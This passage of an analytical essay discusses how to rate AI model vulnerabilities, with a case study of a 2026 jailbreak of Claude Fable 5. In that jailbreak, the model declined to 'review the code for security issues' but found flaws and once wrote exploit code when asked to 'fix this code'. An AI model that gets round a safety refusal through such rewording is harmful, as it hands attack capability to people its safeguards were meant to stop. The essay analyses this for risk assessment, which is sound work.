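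The best-known explanation is the "normalization of deviance", which the sociologist Diane Vaughan described in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). When engineers first saw the damage, which the design had not predicted, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. The safe return made the next instance of damage look normal, and engineers accepted slightly more each time. Vaughan found that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with lives, so telling staff to obey procedures would not have prevented it.

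A security team can drift in the same way. It might leave a flaw open past its deadline because it is hard to exploit, see no attack, and leave the next one open longer. After two years the team has made many late fixes and had no known break-ins, and somebody may cite that record as proof that the deadlines are too strict. They may be right, but only if the team would have noticed a break-in.

### When every near miss becomes an emergency

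It would also be a mistake to respond to every near miss as if the disaster had happened, because people can investigate only so much. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic's system for monitoring its own use of AI models has a second filtering stage that cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, and researchers then read around 50 cases a week. In two of the tests, the second stage also threw out most of the real problems. Removing it would catch more of them in principle, but the researchers would face about 185 times as many false alarms and would probably stop reading carefully.

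One way to choose which near misses deserve attention is to ask what prevented the harm. Suppose an attacker gets past a classifier, but a second safeguard built for that purpose blocks the account before the attacker gets anything dangerous. The classifier needs fixing, but the event is also some evidence that the second safeguard works. If the only thing that prevented harm was that no attacker came along, the event is no evidence that any safeguard works. The classifier gap looks closer to the second case, although it matters that would-be weapon makers are rare and likely to remain so.

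Harsh reactions can also discourage companies from disclosing near misses. Anthropic said it published its failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web noted in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. An assessor who lowers only Anthropic's rating because of the gap treats its rivals' silence as evidence of safety, when they may not have looked. The better response is to ask each rival whether its classifiers run on contractor traffic and how it knows.

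Aviation has dealt with this problem by making it safer to report near misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of them from pilots and others, and the US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation. As a result, safety staff hear about far more near misses and can save full investigations for those that keep recurring or ended well only by luck.

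## How an assessor should weigh the two grounds

An assessor who considers exploit difficulty and a quick fix separately, and records what each depends on, can give credit for both without overstating either. The five steps below combine ideas from software security and AI risk assessment and are not an established standard.

1. Rate the flaw's inherent risk, before crediting any safeguard or fix.
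2. Credit difficulty only against named attackers, and give the credit an expiry date.
3. Credit the fix only for the time it is in force and the variants it stops.
4. Rate the system separately, and let the discovery raise the estimate of flaws nobody has found.
5. Report both ratings, what "low" means, and what would change them.

### The five steps on an invented jailbreak

Suppose a jailbreak gets a hosted AI model to help with bank fraud. If anyone could use it, casual fraudsters would make 900 attempts a year and organised gangs 100. Half the attempts would succeed. Each success would cost the victims $1,000 if a casual fraudster made the attempt and $20,000 if a gang did. The inherent risk is 900 × 0.5 × $1,000 plus 100 × 0.5 × $20,000, or $1.45 million a year.

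An assessor who starts from this figure can see how much of the final rating depends on each safeguard. If a safeguard turns out not to be running, as happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms, the assessor can add back the risk it was assumed to remove. Starting from this figure also makes it harder to lower the rating twice for the same difficulty of exploitation.

Now suppose the jailbreak takes skill that gangs can hire and casual fraudsters can't. That removes $450,000 and leaves $1 million, more than two thirds of the total. A reader who saw only "hard to exploit" would probably expect a much bigger reduction. The credit should end when somebody publishes the prompt or on a set retest date, perhaps three months away, because AI tools keep reducing the skill attacks require.

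The developer hears of the jailbreak after 60 days and fixes it within a day. By then the gangs have had 61 days to use it and have done about $167,000 of harm on average, which the fix doesn't undo. Tests with new variants suggest that the fix cuts the gangs' success rate by 90%, so the residual risk over the next year is $100,000.

The system's risk rating can rise even when the known jailbreak's rating falls. Suppose the assessor had expected the model to have three jailbreaks like this one, each with a risk of $1 million a year. Testers found this one so easily that the assessor now expects four more. The system's risk has risen from $3 million to $4.1 million a year, although the risk from the known jailbreak has fallen by 90%. If the testers had needed far longer than expected to find it, the estimate for the system might have fallen.

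Finally, an assessor who calls a risk "low" has to say whether that means little harm is likely in total, or that the product adds little to what attackers could do without it. The second, called marginal risk, can be close to zero while the total is large. thezvi praised Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report for covering both.

The assessor should also write down in advance what would change the rating. thezvi expects that if a model crosses a developer's risk threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. That is harder to do quietly if the conditions have already been written down.

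### The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards were supposed to keep that ability from the public.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5's safeguards on code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read their paper at Anthropic's request, describes the tests in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. Fable 5 refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when asked to "fix this code". The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the patches.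 Kahn (2026) pointed out in *‘Fix this code’* that an attacker could make the same request to look for flaws, because a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that demonstrated how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to take it to the Treasury secretary. The White House asked the National Security Agency (NSA) to help review the matter. WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude* (2026) reported that the NSA believed it was possible to remove Fable 5's guardrails.

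On 12 June the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that led Anthropic to switch off both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy them, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the order. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source at Anthropic said the government had given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat.

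Anthropic then tried the task on other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the flaws Fable 5 had found. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Sacks rejected the company's view that the jailbreak wasn't serious, arguing that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to describe as anything but serious (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set.

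Anthropic then added the classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Government testers at CAISI tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong, according to Anthropic. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

### "It gave little", "it was narrow" and "it was fixed"

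Anthropic argued for a low rating on the grounds that the jailbreak gave attackers little help, was narrow, and had been fixed. People treated these claims as one during the dispute, but each needs its own evidence.

The evidence that the jailbreak gave little is the comparison with weaker models. It shows that what Amazon's researchers got out of Fable 5 took no special ability, but it is less informative about what else the technique could get. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the flaws in the demonstration as previously known, minor and relatively simple. When strong and weak models can both find such easy flaws, their success doesn't show how far apart their abilities are. A better test would use the same request on code whose flaws weaker models miss.

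Even if Anthropic's comparison was accurate, the government could still have had a reason to worry. But the government hadn't made its case. Its order gave no specific details of the danger, and two weeks later CNAS still described the severity as contested.

"Narrow" meant that the technique unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of hacking abilities. That limits what an attacker can do, but it doesn't necessarily limit the number of victims. In principle, anyone can ask a model to fix any program whose code they have. An assessor should therefore ask separately how many kinds of attack a jailbreak helps with and how many targets it can be used against.

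Calling the vulnerability "fixed" describes only the period after the new classifier went into service. It doesn't show that little happened between 9 and 12 June, when the public could use the model without that classifier. Moussouris had argued that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed". Anthropic showed that it could block the technique, but doing so hindered defenders roughly as much as she had predicted.

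An assessor also can't give full credit to both the claim that the jailbreak gave attackers little and the claim that the fix made users safer. When the new classifier blocks a request, Anthropic sends it to Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that found the same flaws. Blocking the jailbreak therefore removed much risk only if the jailbreak gave attackers something that Opus 4.8 wouldn't.

### Rating the Fable 5 jailbreak

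The inherent risk is low if the jailbreak unlocks only what Amazon demonstrated, and high if it unlocks most of Mythos 5's hacking ability. An assessor in June should have reported that whole range and said that testing the jailbreak on harder code would narrow it.

Anyone can type "fix this code", so difficulty is no reason to rate this jailbreak's risk as low. A low rating has to rest on the claim that the jailbreak gave users little, so that claim needs the closest checking.

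An assessor can credit the fix with reducing risk from 1 July, for the reported technique. The model was off from 12 June until then, so no jailbreak of it could do any harm during that time. That leaves about three and a half days of public exposure, which is short but long enough to search a lot of code.

Amazon's discovery shouldn't have raised the estimate of unknown jailbreaks by much. Anthropic had warned at launch that people would find some. CNAS noted that Anthropic's model card for Fable 5 already described a jailbreak that UK AISI had developed within hours for single questions and extended within days to long tasks. Anyone who had read that would have expected Amazon to find something.

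At the end of June, an assessor might have reported:

- **The reported jailbreak:** low marginal risk, because weaker public models find the same flaws. The rating goes up if the same request gets Fable 5 to find flaws that those models miss.
- **The system:** higher than for the reported jailbreak, because expert testers have already jailbroken the model for long tasks. The rating goes up if somebody finds a universal jailbreak, and comes down if new testers spend much longer and find little.

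Lutnick's letter lifting the controls was vaguer. According to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, he reserved the right to reimpose them "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic broke its commitments. The warning is fair, but nobody could use the first condition to predict when the government would act.

### Who has to prove what

Without a test on harder code, the outcome depended on who had to prove their case. Anthropic thought the government needed more than a narrow jailbreak to justify recalling a widely used product. Sacks thought Anthropic should fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model first.

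One way to settle this is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. An assessor who wants to keep the expected cost down should follow this rule:

**treat the risk as high if the chance that it is high exceeds cost of over-rating ÷ (cost of over-rating + cost of under-rating)**

If over-rating a flaw wastes $10,000 of staff time and under-rating it leads to $90,000 of losses, someone who wants a low rating has to show that the chance of a high risk is below a threshold of 10%. If under-rating would cost $10 million instead, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. When the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50% and neither side has the heavier burden.

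Anthropic's draft severity scale sets a minimum level that reviewers can't lower, which puts the burden of proof on people who want a lower rating. The scale would not have settled the Fable 5 dispute, because the minimum depends on the capability gain, which is what the two sides disagreed about.

The security company Sola Security takes nearly the opposite approach. Many products check companies' cloud systems against a list of rules and give every violation of a rule the same severity, wherever it occurs. Goldberg and Engelberg (2026), in *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, had an AI agent investigate 9,967 findings that two such products had rated High. The agent looked at how each company had set up its systems, then lowered 58.5% of the ratings, raised 16.6% and left the rest unchanged.

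The agent had to observe one protection that got in the way of the attack before it could lower a rating. Before raising one, it had to find evidence that the flaw was worse than usual in that company's system and check for firewalls and other protections that might stop an attacker. For example, one rule flags settings that let too many outside addresses connect. The agent lowered the rating where only the company's own network could reach the system and raised it where there was a route from the internet. For 62 of 138 rules, the agent raised the ratings of some findings and lowered the ratings of others.

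Goldberg and Engelberg checked the deciding facts against the live systems of one product's customers. Where the check gave a clear answer, 99.4% of the facts were right. If every fact they couldn't check was wrong, the figure would be 81.8%. They had no records of attacks, so the study can't show that attackers are more likely to exploit the findings the agent raised.

The split between 58.5% and 16.6% doesn't show that security products usually exaggerate severity, because the study's design made downgrades more likely. The agent needed less evidence to lower a rating than to raise one, a High finding could rise only one level, and the study left out findings that started at Medium or Low.

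Sola's rule suits a security team with thousands of generic ratings, facts it can look up, and a chance to correct mistakes later. A minimum rating is better for a few serious findings, especially if the person rating them would benefit from a low score and the arguments for lowering it are guesses about attackers. A company could also combine the two by lowering a rating for a verified fact, such as "no route from the internet", but not for an untested opinion, such as "few people could do this". Under either rule, a search that finds nothing shouldn't lower a rating by itself, and Goldberg and Engelberg's agent doesn't lower ratings on that basis.

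For a product like Fable 5, the developer should have to show before release that its safeguards work, since it has the best access to them and chooses the release date. Once many people depend on the product, officials who want to withdraw it over a flaw should also have to show what the flaw lets attackers do that they couldn't do already. Officials may need to act before the evidence is complete, in which case they should start with the least disruptive measure that would contain the danger.

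CNAS proposed that the government reproduce a reported jailbreak, test it on other companies' models, and then choose a response, such as patching, limiting access to users with verified identities, or cutting off public access. The Commerce Department went almost straight to an order that cut off public access. There was no interagency review, and a department official told Congress that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

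### The cost of rating a flaw too high

Over-rating a risk also harms people, even though it can look cautious. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5, hundreds of millions of people, by the company's account, lost access for more than two weeks. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, because it had taken the best models away from defenders.

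The signatories also argued that other models could review code similarly. That weakens their complaint a little, because if GPT-5.5 is a good enough substitute for an attacker, it should be nearly good enough for a defender doing the same task. Their complaint is stronger for other tasks defenders might have used Fable 5 for. People who used it for work unrelated to security also lost access to it.

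Some of the disruption to users continued after the model came back, because the new classifier blocks more harmless requests. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a stricter classifier blocks an extra 0.1% of harmless requests. It then blocks about ten more harmless requests for every request an attacker makes. That may be worth it to stop a serious attack, but not if the attacker can get the same answer from another model.

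Over-rating wastes security teams' time. Suppose the Sola agent's new ratings were all correct, and a team could fix only 1,000 of the 9,967 findings. All 9,967 were originally rated High, so the team would have no reason to start with any particular one. If it picked at random, about 585 of its repairs would go to findings that deserved a lower rating, and it would fix only about 166 of the roughly 1,650 that deserved a higher one.

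### When a small chance of catastrophe remains

A flaw can be hard to exploit and quickly fixed and still be among the most important on an assessor's list. If a jailbreak has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, the expected toll is ten deaths a year, which is far more than most software flaws cause. An assessor who reported only that such an attack is very unlikely would be correct but would mislead readers about the risk.

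With probabilities this small, the assessor also has to allow for mistakes in the assessment. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in a million according to the safety argument, but there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious error and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The overall chance is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 1 in 91,000. That is about eleven times the figure in the argument, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of an error.

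If better safeguards cut the 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million but left the chance of an error unchanged, the overall risk would fall by only about 8%. Halving the chance of a serious error would reduce the overall risk by about 45%. The developer in this example would do better to have someone check the argument for errors than to improve the safeguards.

Anthropic made this kind of allowance in August 2026, when it rated the risk of harmful actions by its models "low" because of increased uncertainty, although its separate claims implied "very low". thezvi agreed that the reasoning was doubtful enough to justify "low", even for someone who accepted most of the claims.

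This reasoning is easy to abuse, because anybody can invent a tiny probability of an enormous disaster and use it to demand almost any precaution. The assessor should at least describe how the flaw would lead to the disaster and why other tools wouldn't do just as well. Precautions can also have unlikely but terrible effects. If withdrawing a model would leave a hospital's software unpatched, the assessor should include the risk of resulting deaths in the same calculation.

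### Who does the rating

Developers rate most of their own flaws. They have the logs, the code and the people who understand the system, but they also lose money when the rating is high. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor.

The others involved weren't neutral either. The administration was already fighting Anthropic over military uses of its models. Moussouris was independent of the company, but Anthropic had chosen her, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper. None of this makes anyone's claims false, but it does mean that outsiders needed to see the evidence, and most couldn't.

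METR, the independent evaluator, showed how useful an outside reader can be when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. That part argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker Anthropic models automating research and development was very low; it wasn't about a vulnerability. Anthropic gave METR some unpublished material for the review.

METR agreed that the risk was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer choices, and said its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and its argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

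METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied on the original report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Anthropic planned changes to the report, but METR still found the conclusion poorly supported in its updated review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

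Weak support for a rating is a problem even when the rating is correct, because a developer that reuses the same method on a more capable model could get "very low" again when it is no longer true. An assessor who sees only the final rating can't notice this. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to thezvi, it hadn't requested one for the August report, which disclosed the eleven-month classifier gap.
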